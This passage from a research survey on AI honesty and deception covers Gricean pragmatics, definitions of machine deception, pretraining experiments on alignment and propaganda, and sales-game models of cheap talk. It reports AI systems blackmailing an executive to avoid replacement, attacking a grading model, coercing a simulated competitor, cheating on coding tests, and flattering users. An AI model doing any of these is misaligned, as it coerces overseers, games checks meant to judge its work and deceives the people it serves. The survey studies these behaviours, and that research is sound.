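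Premise 2 is the weakest step. We may owe the chatbot nothing only because we can't hurt it, and it might still give our goals their proper weight. Almotahari allows that an adult may have discursive respect for a small child who owes none in return, because the adult is the more capable partner. He sets such exchanges aside as not fully Gricean, but someone who asks a chatbot for legal help may depend on it much as the child depends on the adult. He could insist that a disposition doesn't count as respect unless it creates obligations. Premise 1 would then be harder to accept, because Grice required only that speakers contribute what the exchange needs.

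Whether chatbots can be harmed is also disputed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories it considers suggest that language agents, which are systems built around language models, can have beliefs and desires. If frustrating a desire harms whoever has it, these agents could perhaps be harmed.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also conclude that chatbots cannot assert things, but their argument doesn't rely on respect. They argue that an asserter's words must have the function of describing something, and that others must be able to sanction the asserter. A base model's output lacks this function. Fine-tuning for correctness may supply it, but doesn't make sanctions possible. Mary could suffer from losing John's trust, but the chatbot has nothing comparable to lose. Customers can still hold the agency responsible, since people can use AI systems to make assertions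 on their behalf.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. It tested twelve models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, but asserting it is absurd because asserting something normally conveys that one believes it. Like people, the models generally judged these sentences less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than contradictions. They accepted such a sentence much more often when a pupil was reading its first half aloud from a worksheet. This context raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary sentence.

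However, the models did not seem to reach these judgements by reasoning about speakers. When Zheng and colleagues asked what a speaker could say in various situations, the models' answers matched the speaker's beliefs, even when the evidence pointed the other way. A speaker who had good evidence of rain but did not believe it would only deny that it was raining. But when the models interpreted someone else's words, their answers allowed that such a speaker might say the absurd sentence. In some models, more than 89 per cent of the written reasoning mentioned G. E. Moore, the philosopher who discovered the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Eleven of the twelve models were open-weight and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

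Grice's theory may also be the wrong standard. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that it relies on assumptions about people that don't suit predictive systems, and that the rational speech act model fits them better. Under that model, the woman in the café example counted as cooperative if her choice of words depended in the right way on which man was her brother. A chatbot could be cooperative in this less demanding sense whether or not we owe it anything.

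### Honesty as a reason for trust

AI developers often say they want their models to be honest, which researchers commonly take to mean saying only what one believes. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, think this standard is too weak. They define an act as honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together, and a dishonest act as one that gives objective reasons for distrust. A reason is objective if a well-meaning bystander who knew all the facts would take it into account, so Mary's answer may be dishonest even if John trusts her more after hearing it.

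They argue that being honest in conversation means following the cooperative principle. Their example is St Athanasius, who was rowing along a river when he met his persecutors coming the other way. When they asked where the traitor Athanasius was, he replied, "Not far away," and rowed past. He believed what he said and had good evidence for it, so he satisfied the maxim of Quality. But like Mary, he gave less information than the exchange required. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues treat honesty as a matter of degree, so Athanasius was less dishonest than an outright liar, and the danger to his life probably excused him.

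They also add a maxim they call Consideration, which says that speakers should not state something if they have reason to think that the listener, given the stakes, would not rely on it after learning the speaker's evidence. For example, Bob is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, and he asks Norma whether it will rain. Norma has seen the forecast and reasonably believes that it won't, but she knows that she is sometimes wrong. Her evidence is good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but Bob would not want to stake his safety on it.

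That evidence includes what speakers know about themselves. Suze is so fond of Jeremy that she notices only the good parts of his music and sincerely believes it is great. She also knows she tends to flatter people without realising it. If Jeremy is deciding whether to send the music to a producer, simply telling him it is great would not be fully honest. One could argue that Grice's demand for adequate evidence already covers these cases, because what is adequate depends on the stakes. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues agree that the requirement was implicit in his cooperative principle, but think none of his maxims states it.

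In 2021, Owain Evans and colleagues raised a problem with allowing a system to say only what it believes, which is that the system then has an incentive to believe whatever is useful to say. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also address this problem, using the example of a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat so that he can pass a flat-earth society's lie detector. At the meeting he says what he believes, but this is part of a dishonest plan, and an honest agent would not take the pill.

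They nevertheless see three limits to honesty as a goal for AI:

- It applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. We rely on an alarm clock, but it doesn't betray us when it fails. Anthropic describes its model Claude in personal terms, so honesty could apply to it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want their proposed "Scientist AI" to have no agency, in which case its safety would have to rest on reliability instead.
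- An honest system can still lack good values. If a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding, the right thing to do may be to lie.
- What honesty requires depends on the speaker's role, and chatbots have no settled role. A lawyer in court may keep quiet about facts that would harm her client, but a friend who kept quiet about the same facts might be dishonest. People use chatbots as friends, doctors and research assistants, sometimes within one conversation. A chatbot that takes a desperate person's question for an academic one could do serious harm with an honest answer.

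The letting chatbot's role is also unclear. Customers should expect it to volunteer every drawback if it is their adviser, but not if it is the agency's salesman. In either role, its reply about the neighbours misleads a customer who has asked directly about a nightclub.

### Deception without intention

Another approach avoids the question of what a chatbot intends. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, adapts Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception to AI systems. This is the definition that fitted the drongo's false alarms. Under the adapted version, the letting chatbot deceives a customer if the customer books a viewing as if there were no nightclub nearby and the booking benefits the chatbot.

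Kenton and colleagues made one change by including withheld signals. Searcy and Nowicki had left these out because biologists had mostly discussed them in cooperative situations, whereas most studies of animal signals concern situations where no one expects cooperation, such as fights. Kenton and colleagues want AI systems to cooperate with people, so they count a chatbot as able to deceive by saying nothing.

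Like Searcy and Nowicki, they leave intention out of their definition, because it is hard to attribute to existing systems and perhaps to future ones. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a similar definition for the same reason.

The definition still has to specify what counts as a benefit to the system. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it could be either a better score on the training objective, such as a higher reward, or progress towards a goal that researchers infer from the system's behaviour in situations unlike its training. The two can differ, because a system may learn a goal that only happened to match the objective during training.

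If we judge by the training objective, a base model cannot deceive anyone, because its training rewarded only accurate prediction, regardless of how readers respond. This holds even if the model continues a fraudster's email so convincingly that someone sends money. To say that the model itself deceived the victim, we would need evidence that it had acquired a goal that the payment served.

Kenton and colleagues define manipulation in a similar way. A system manipulates a person who registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits it, if the response comes about in at least one of three ways:

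- the system has bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost if they don't comply.

Flattery, guilt-tripping and a threat to end the conversation could all qualify as manipulation. So could most deception, since a false belief is a faulty mental state. The test is still narrower than Dawkins and Krebs's biological definition. If the letting chatbot attracts a customer by truthfully mentioning a garden, it gains from the customer's response but normally does none of these three things.

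Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It could cover graphic images of the dangers of smoking, a story that plays on readers' emotions, or a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief. They accept this as a notable drawback, but would rather know about such cases, even those that benefit the person. They also leave open whether manipulation is always wrong.

### Where the verdicts differ

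Mary's answer is dishonest under one approach because she withholds what John needs to know, and functionally deceptive under the other because he responds as if she hadn't seen Valentino, which spares her an argument.

They differ over honest mistakes and white lies. For an honest mistake, suppose the letting chatbot says there is no nightclub because its map is out of date, and the customer books a viewing. For a white lie, suppose a man asks a chatbot whether the speech he gave at a wedding was any good. The speech was dull, but the chatbot says it was moving, and he feels better.

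| Case | Trust-based account | Functional definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mary's true answer | Dishonest | Deceptive |
| The chatbot's true answer about the neighbours | Dishonest, if it makes sense to treat the chatbot as a person | Deceptive if a viewing benefits the chatbot, otherwise an error |
| The mistake from an old map | Honest, if the evidence was good enough for the stakes | Deceptive if a viewing benefits the chatbot, otherwise an error |
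| The white lie about the speech | Dishonest but perhaps justified, if it makes sense to treat the chatbot as a person | Deceptive if the man's response benefits the chatbot |

Kenton and colleagues say that white lies count as deception, because their definition doesn't depend on whether the listener benefits. It does require that the system benefit. The chatbot's white lie is therefore deceptive if developers reward the chatbot for high ratings and the man gives it one, but not if nothing he does affects its reward or serves any goal it has.

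The verdict on the old map is harder to accept. Kenton and colleagues introduced the benefit condition to separate deception from error, but an error can also benefit a system by luck. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes three signs that a false signal is more than a lucky error. The signal becomes more likely as the benefit to the system increases, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what people believe and do. An old map would produce the same mistake repeatedly, and the mistake would affect bookings. But the map would also show nightclubs that have since closed, which would put some customers off, so the chatbot's errors would not become more likely as their benefit to it increased.

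The survey's formal definition is less successful at avoiding questions about the mind. It compares the listener's belief with the system's, whereas Kenton and colleagues compare the listener's belief with the facts. To apply the survey's definition, researchers would first have to establish that the chatbot believes there is a nightclub.

Intention can also be defined by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues, in which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is why it chose one policy over another. To apply this to the letting chatbot, a tester could tell it that the customer has already booked a viewing. If the chatbot now mentions the nightclub, it probably left the nightclub out before to get the booking. The chatbot with the old map would give the same wrong answer either way, and Ward and colleagues' definition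 of deception excludes such accidental misleading.

A chatbot might also keep quiet in this test out of a habit that its training rewarded. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows a distinction from animal research between conditioned deception and complex, or tactical, deception. Leaving out nightclubs by habit would be conditioned deception. It would be tactical if the chatbot worked out what each customer would do if it mentioned one. The functional definition covers both, which is useful for protecting customers because both kinds mislead them in the same way, but it is little help in predicting how the chatbot would behave in a new situation.

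The functional definition is easier to apply because researchers don't have to decide whether models have intentions. They can check what a chatbot left out, ask customers what they now believe, and count bookings. They still have to know what benefits the chatbot. If the agency rewards it for each booking, keeping quiet about the nightclub increases its reward. This is probably also true if the agency rewards high ratings and collects them as soon as the chat ends. If the agency collects them after the customer's first night in the flat, keeping quiet is likely to lower the score. The reply and the customer's false belief are the same in all three cases, but if benefit means reward, the reply is deceptive only in the first two. An outside researcher who doesn't know how the agency trained the chatbot could show that it misled customers, but might not be able to tell whether this was deception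 or error.

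## Changing the training text to change the model

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from its training text is to change the text, retrain the model and compare the results. Few researchers have done this, because training a model from scratch is expensive. The clearest experiment so far varied text about AI systems but did not change the advice, advertising and lies that people write for one another.

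### Adding documents about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on many accounts of badly behaved AI behave badly themselves. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI and about sinister machines such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9 per cent of the main collection. For the other two, they added about 1 per cent of invented documents to ordinary web text, describing badly behaved AI systems for one model and well-behaved ones for the other.

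Other language models wrote the invented documents as news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries. Each document described an AI in a difficult situation, what the AI did, and why it rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Tice and colleagues call the second choice misaligned. They based some questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety and others on textbooks. They generated thousands of documents for each question in the first group but none for the textbook questions, which test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

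| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had a large effect, even on questions they didn't cover. The negative ones raised the score by only six points on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook questions.

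Tice and colleagues presented the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would make the misaligned choice 50 per cent of the time. The baseline model, trained on ordinary text, did so 45 per cent of the time. This is slightly better than having no preference, so it is not evidence that ordinary text makes models prefer misaligned choices. Text about AI still seems to have done some harm, since removing it lowered the rate of misaligned choices.

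### What survived fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models in the same way, first training them to imitate answers in 2.15 million conversations, then giving them preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with positive documents still made misaligned choices less often than the model trained on ordinary text (9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent), though fine-tuning had reduced the difference.

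Unexpectedly, after fine-tuning, the model trained on the negative documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behaviour early in training may make it easier for fine-tuning to target. However, in some versions of the experiment where they added the negative documents only towards the end of pretraining (when a model learns to predict text), the increase in misaligned choices persisted after fine-tuning.

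Positive documents also worked when added late. The researchers trained one model on them only in an extra stage at the end of pretraining, using about a tenth as many added tokens. After fine-tuning, this model made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on them throughout. Developers could therefore try this on an existing base model instead of training a new one.

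The positive documents did not protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that models trained on each of Tice and colleagues' four versions of the pretraining text showed this effect, including those that made the fewest misaligned choices before fine-tuning.

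The models also became somewhat less capable. The fine-tuned models that had received positive documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven standard tests. The model that received them throughout pretraining fell from 66 to 55 per cent on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once, so they could not measure how much of the decline was due to chance.

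The test is also only an indirect measure of how models communicate. It combines deception and flattery with other problems, such as seeking power and resisting shutdown, and gives no separate figure for honesty. Choosing between two written actions is much easier than deciding what to tell a customer who hasn't mentioned nightclubs. The experiment is still good evidence that a small amount of text can change which action a model picks for an AI.

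### Learning many characters and selecting one

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, offer an explanation for such results in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns from text to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They don't claim the idea is original.

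To illustrate a simulated character, they gave a base version of Claude the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference that ruins her chances. To produce this, the model had to represent what David wanted and what an employer would infer from faint praise, but simulating a manipulative speaker did not make the model itself manipulative.

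On this account, each fine-tuning example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Suppose a base model treats whoever answers questions about flats as an honest adviser with probability 0.8 and as a salesman with probability 0.2. The adviser leaves out a nearby nightclub 5 per cent of the time, and the salesman does so 80 per cent of the time. If a training example leaves it out, the probability that the speaker is a salesman becomes

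(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.8

The model should now also assign a higher probability to the speaker exaggerating and flattering, although the example contained neither. But if the prompt had asked only for the flat's good points, the adviser would have left out the nightclub too, and the example would be weak evidence about the speaker. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, and why it goes away when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. They think the claim that fine-tuning only updates probabilities in this way is somewhat too strong. Emergent misalignment may also be less general than it first appeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a replication attempt that got consistent results in only two of twelve open models.

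The same argument gives developers a reason not to train a model to tell small lies. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its instructions confidential. If the company trains it to say "I don't know" when a user asks about them, the answer is false, and Marks and colleagues predict that the chatbot will become more willing to lie in other situations. Training it to say "I can't say" would keep the instructions confidential without this risk.

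Documents about AI could shape the assistant because it is an AI character. In one study that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on text describing an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it used German, although its training text included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another case, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Fine-tuning is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

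*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to character traits. In OLMo-3, these patterns appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Fine-tuning changed how strongly the model expressed them but did not erase them. The study does not establish which kinds of text produced them.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the possibility that fine-tuning assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers rather than from any one person, so that it inherits values nobody chose. A chatbot could then explain medicine like a careful doctor but describe a flat like an owner advertising it.

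Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a finished model's behaviour its character explains. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other extreme, the model has alien goals and plays the assistant only while this serves them. On an intermediate view, fine-tuning creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters. If a company rewards a chatbot for keeping users talking, the reward might teach the model to manipulate them by switching to whichever character holds their attention, even if none of the characters it learned from the training text has that aim.

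One experiment suggests that fine-tuning can affect more than the assistant's own lines. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide whether the model got a probability puzzle, which it normally prefers, or a request to help poison a city's water. The message stopped before the result, and the model had to continue it. When heads meant the puzzle, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The base version did not favour the preferred task. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence so far settles which view is right.

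### A leaning towards human norms

*Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 essay from Cosmos Institute, goes further and argues that learning to predict human text gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer. Human writing is full of promises, excuses, accusations and reasons, and a model has to learn how these work to predict it. Fine-tuning then selects from what the model has already learned. On this view, we should expect a model trained on human text to be partly aligned with human values by default.

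This inheritance includes people's faults. Cosmos Institute discusses Anthropic's model Mythos, which tried to attack the model grading its code after that model rejected its work. In a simulated business, Mythos turned a competitor into a dependent customer and threatened to cut off its supplies to control prices. Cosmos Institute compares such behaviour to what people do under pressure, and thinks better instructions, incentives and review could reduce it, as they do with employees.

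The resemblance to people is weak evidence about where the behaviour came from. Human text describes almost every kind of misconduct, so almost anything a model does wrong will resemble something a person has done. A model can also learn to cheat because cheating earns a reward, just as the chatbot trained only on honest guidebooks learned to leave out nightclubs when its owner rewarded bookings.

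Cosmos Institute also considers the objection that a system able to simulate everyone is not bound by anyone's norms, just as an actor who plays saints and villains equally well is not thereby a saint. It replies that such a system has still internalised the norms that fine-tuning needs to work with. This explains why developers can get helpful behaviour from a base model with relatively little further training, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A model that has learned the norms of honesty well has also learned what a dishonest speaker would say, and training with a different reward could bring that out. Cosmos Institute accepts that later training can remove or reverse the behaviour developers have selected.

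The essay gives two findings that would show its account to be wrong:

- base models do not become more or less likely to behave as people do when the framing of a prompt changes;
- fine-tuning can align an agent trained without any human language, demonstrations or feedback as easily as it aligns a language model.

The first is easy to test for but almost certainly won't happen. Any competent base model continues a fraudster's email differently from a letter between friends. This shows it has learned how people write in different situations, which people who raise the actor objection already accept. A model trained entirely on fraudulent emails and their victims' replies could pass the same test without any tendency towards honesty.

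The second would be more informative but is hard to test fairly. An agent that learned only by playing chess against itself has no language, so it can't be honest or dishonest in what it says. Researchers would have to teach it a language before they could compare it with a language model, and if they used human text, the agent would no longer be free of human influence. They could use an artificial language instead, but if the agent then proved hard to align, that might be because it was less capable.

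Changing the human text and keeping the fine-tuning the same would be a better test. Tice and colleagues' results give the essay mixed support. The model trained on ordinary web text showed little preference for aligned actions, which one would not expect if it leaned strongly towards human norms. The model trained without the text about AI chose the aligned action 69 per cent of the time on the article questions. It may have relied more on what it had learned about people, though Tice and colleagues suggest that such a model may simply not know the arguments for misbehaving.

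Cosmos Institute also predicts that larger models should be better aligned because they learn human norms in more detail. Researchers could test this by giving base models of different sizes the same fine-tuning. Comparing successive commercial models is less useful, because their developers usually improve the fine-tuning as well.

### Emotions and blackmail

Some of the essay's support comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, the pattern of activity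 associated with it.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, for example, the vectors' activity changed as Sofroniew and colleagues raised the stated dose from safe to dangerous. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

They then added or subtracted these patterns while the model was running, a technique called steering. In one test, the model played Alex, a company's AI system that learns from emails that a newer system will replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised the situation as a test.

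| Change to the model's internal activity | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |

In a similar scenario, where Kyle was about to restrict the system, the threat was as indirect as the driver's bribe. Alex wrote that it had seen "sensitive personal information about your situation" and suggested discussing alternatives to the restrictions. Alex could deny that this was a threat, but Kyle would almost certainly understand it as one.

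Steering also affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks that had no honest solution. The rate rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent as the researchers changed the steering along the "desperate" vector from strongly negative to strongly positive. In one example, the steered model cheated but its text showed no sign of desperation, so a reader could easily have missed the cause.

Making the model calmer improved its behaviour only in some respects. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made it more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, and subtracting these vectors made it harsher. When one user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With the "loving" vector added, the model called the paintings a "profound gift".

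The researchers changed the vectors directly, so these experiments show that the vectors influence the model's behavior. The evidence that they come from pretraining is less direct. The base and finished models showed similar patterns of emotion activity, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The vectors also responded to the emotions of users and fictional characters, as expected if the model developed them to predict stories and conversations. Fine-tuning mainly made the assistant gloomier, more reflective, and less exuberant or spiteful.

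But Sofroniew and colleagues derived the vectors from the finished model and assumed these meant the same thing in the base model. They also did not train a model on different text to see whether the vectors changed. Their results support the idea that models inherit ways of representing human emotion, but do not show that models inherit a tendency to blackmail, since fine-tuning could have affected how the assistant acts on those representations.

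### Training on persuasive text

None of these experiments varied the amount of persuasive, deceptive or cooperative human writing. Myntti and colleagues came close when they trained separate 1.71-billion-parameter models on different registers of web text. The model trained on advertisements and commercial sites was among the worst on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and did worse than guessing on one set of difficult science questions. Models trained on descriptions and instructions did best, and training on opinion pieces worked surprisingly well. A model trained on all the registers together did better than almost all the single-register models. But the researchers did not test whether the advertising model was more likely to exaggerate or try to sell things.

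The closest experiment with persuasive human text concerns government propaganda. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese, and pretrained it further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then gave each version ordinary fine-tuning in English.

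All three kinds of text made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 random web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

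Such text is already common in training data. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, shared long passages with scripted or state-approved news. The share reached 24 per cent among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

This shows that persuasive text can change the position a model takes, but not that the model learns to persuade. A model trained on flattering property listings might likewise come to treat every street as quiet, and describe it that way to a customer, without adopting a salesman's habit of hiding drawbacks. The effect on the customer could still be serious, because the claim arrives without its source. Someone reading a listing knows that the owner wants to sell, but has less reason to be vigilant when the same claim comes from a chatbot.

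*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that fine-tuning on persuasive text made a model attempt persuasion more often without being asked. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that such fine-tuning made a model better at changing people's attitudes. Neither result shows what happens when the persuasive text is a small part of pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning follows.

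### From stories about AI to human lies

Tice and colleagues' findings apply only in part to ordinary human text, because their documents described AI systems and they tested what an AI assistant would do. A dishonest hotel review describes a hotel, not how an AI should behave. If Marks and colleagues are right that the assistant also draws on human characters, it could still pick up some of the reviewer's habits, but the connection is weaker than with documents about AI.

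The documents also made the behaviour easy to recognise, because they described what the AI chose and why. Lies in ordinary text are rarely labelled, so a model may learn the claims in a fake hotel review without learning that reviewers lie. Fiction and court reports expose deception, but they often also show its bad consequences, and might teach a model to avoid it.

Researchers could test the effect of human text directly by training several models on collections that cover the same subjects but contain different amounts of sales copy. After fine-tuning the models identically, they could ask each one about a flat near a nightclub, without telling it to sell the flat or to be frank, and count how often it mentions the noise. A second set of collections could keep the amount of sales copy constant but vary how much of it is false, which would separate the effects of persuasion from those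 of deception.

The main obstacle is computing time. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 AI chips, and a convincing study would need several models for each mixture. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) avoids this problem by using small models and artificial data instead of natural language. It varied the share of pretraining data that contained a "misaligned" version of each task from 32.5 to 100 per cent, trained the models to behave well, and then fine-tuned them on a narrow kind of misbehaviour. For tasks that were harder to learn, the spread of misbehaviour to other areas seemed to depend on earlier exposure to the misaligned version. If human text has a similar effect, a model trained on many sales pitches might answer honestly by default, but adopt a salesman's other habits more readily once a company starts rewarding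 it for bookings.

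## Predicting people in a repeated sales game

A seller knows whether a product is good, but the buyer has only her word for it. She makes the same profit from every sale, so she wants him to think every product is good. Economists use games like this to work out when people should believe someone who has a reason to lie. Researchers have also used one to test how well language models predict human buyers' choices, before and after fine-tuning.

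Suppose a good product is worth 10 to the buyer, a bad one is worth 0, and the price is 6. Half of all products are good. The seller's messages are cheap talk, like those in Diplomacy, because sending them does not directly affect her payoff and they do not bind her.

### Why a single message carries no information

If the buyer ignores the message, he should refuse. The average product is worth 5 and costs 6, so he would lose 1 on average. Buying makes sense only if he is at least 60 per cent sure that the product is good, since 0.6 × 10 = 6.

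A message could make him that sure only if the seller said different things about good and bad products. But if she said "good" only when it was true, and he believed her, she could gain 6 by saying it about a bad product too. She will therefore say it every time, and he will still be only 50 per cent sure. Other wordings fail in the same way, because she will use whichever message sells best, whatever the product is like. The buyer should therefore refuse to buy, whatever she says. Game theorists call this outcome babbling. It is wasteful, because he would pay 6 for a product worth 10, but she cannot convince him that she has one.

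Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender then reports only a rough category, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. For example, suppose a mechanic knows how many hours of work a car needs, and any number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The customer wants to pay for exactly that many hours. The mechanic wants to charge for one hour more, but no more than that, because other customers are waiting.

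The customer can't trust an exact figure, because the mechanic would inflate it. But the mechanic can credibly say "small job" when the car needs less than 3 hours and "big job" when it needs more. The customer then pays for the middle of the range, which is 1.5 or 6.5 hours. If the car needs exactly 3 hours, the mechanic would like to charge for 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so he gains nothing by choosing the wrong category. If he wanted only half an hour extra, he could credibly use three categories. If he wanted 2.5 hours extra or more, the customer would learn nothing from what he said. The seller in the sales game is like this last mechanic, because she wants a sale however bad the product is.

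### When honesty pays

A seller who meets a buyer only once has no reputation to protect, like the driver who may never meet the police officer again. Now suppose the game repeats forever. In each round, the product is good with probability q. The buyer trusts the seller until he buys a bad product, then leaves permanently.

The seller's discount factor, δ, measures how much she values money in the next round compared with money now. If δ is 0.9, a payment of 6 in the next round is worth 5.4 to her today. She is tempted to lie only when the product is bad. A lie then earns her 6 now and nothing afterwards. If she tells the truth, she earns nothing now but an average of 6q in every later round. Honesty pays if

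δ × 6q / (1 − δ) ≥ 6

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + q)

When half of the products are good, δ must be at least 2/3. If only one in ten is good, δ must be at least 0.91, because an honest seller then makes few sales and has less future income to lose. These thresholds don't depend on the price. The buyer also benefits from her honesty, gaining 4 from each good product, or an average of 2 per round when half are good. In a single-round game, he would refuse to buy and gain nothing.

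A seller who can bind herself to a rule in advance can earn more by recommending some bad products than by being completely honest. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the best rule for such a seller. In this example, of every six products, she would recommend all three good ones and two of the three bad ones. A recommended product would then be good 60 per cent of the time, which is just enough for the buyer to buy, and she would sell five products out of six instead of three. A reputation can have a similar effect when new buyers can see how she treated earlier ones. The drongo's mixture of true and false alarms works in much the same way.

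The experiment with human buyers had 20 rounds. In theory, a known ending removes the reason for honesty. The seller has no later sales to protect in round 20, so the buyer should refuse whatever she says. She then has nothing to protect in round 19 either, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. But if the buyer trusts her until she cheats him, she should stay honest for most of the game. If the product in round 18 is bad, lying earns her 6, while telling the truth preserves sales worth 9 on average over the last two rounds, assuming she values later payments as much as immediate ones. She clearly gains by lying only in round 20. How people play therefore depends on how far ahead they think and how much trust they expect from each other.

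### The human buyers

*GLEE* is a collection of economic games in which players can message one another. The researchers recruited people online and paid them partly according to their results. In the sales game, the human buyers faced Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the seller. The seller had a name such as "Alice", and nobody told the buyers it was a language model. After each round, the buyers learned whether the product had been good.

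In one version, the price was $100, a good product was worth $120, a bad one was worth nothing, and one in three was good. A buyer needed to be 83 per cent sure that a product was good before buying it. The researchers excluded players who failed attention checks, including the 18 per cent in the sales game who could not identify the price afterwards.

The human buyers earned more than any of the 13 language models that played the same role, though the people had faced only one kind of seller. The collection also contains many games between models. Buyers in the sales game bought fewer good products and more bad ones when sellers could write freely instead of just recommending the product or not. Both changes were about 13 percentage points when the seller knew what a good product was worth to the buyer and faced the same buyer throughout.

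### Comparing base and fine-tuned models

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and a fine-tuned model from the same developer, on 10,050 human decisions. Buyers in the sales game, which the researchers call the persuasion game, made 3,180 of these decisions. The rest came from bargaining over a sum of money, negotiating a price, and two repeated "matrix games", in which both players choose between two actions and a table gives the payoffs. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate with the other or betray them.

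The models did not have to write anything. Each received the rules and the history of a game up to the point where a person had made a decision. The researchers then read the probabilities that the model gave to the possible next words. Suppose it gave "yes" 54 per cent, "no" 36 per cent and other words the remaining 10 per cent. Its prediction that the buyer would buy is then

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6

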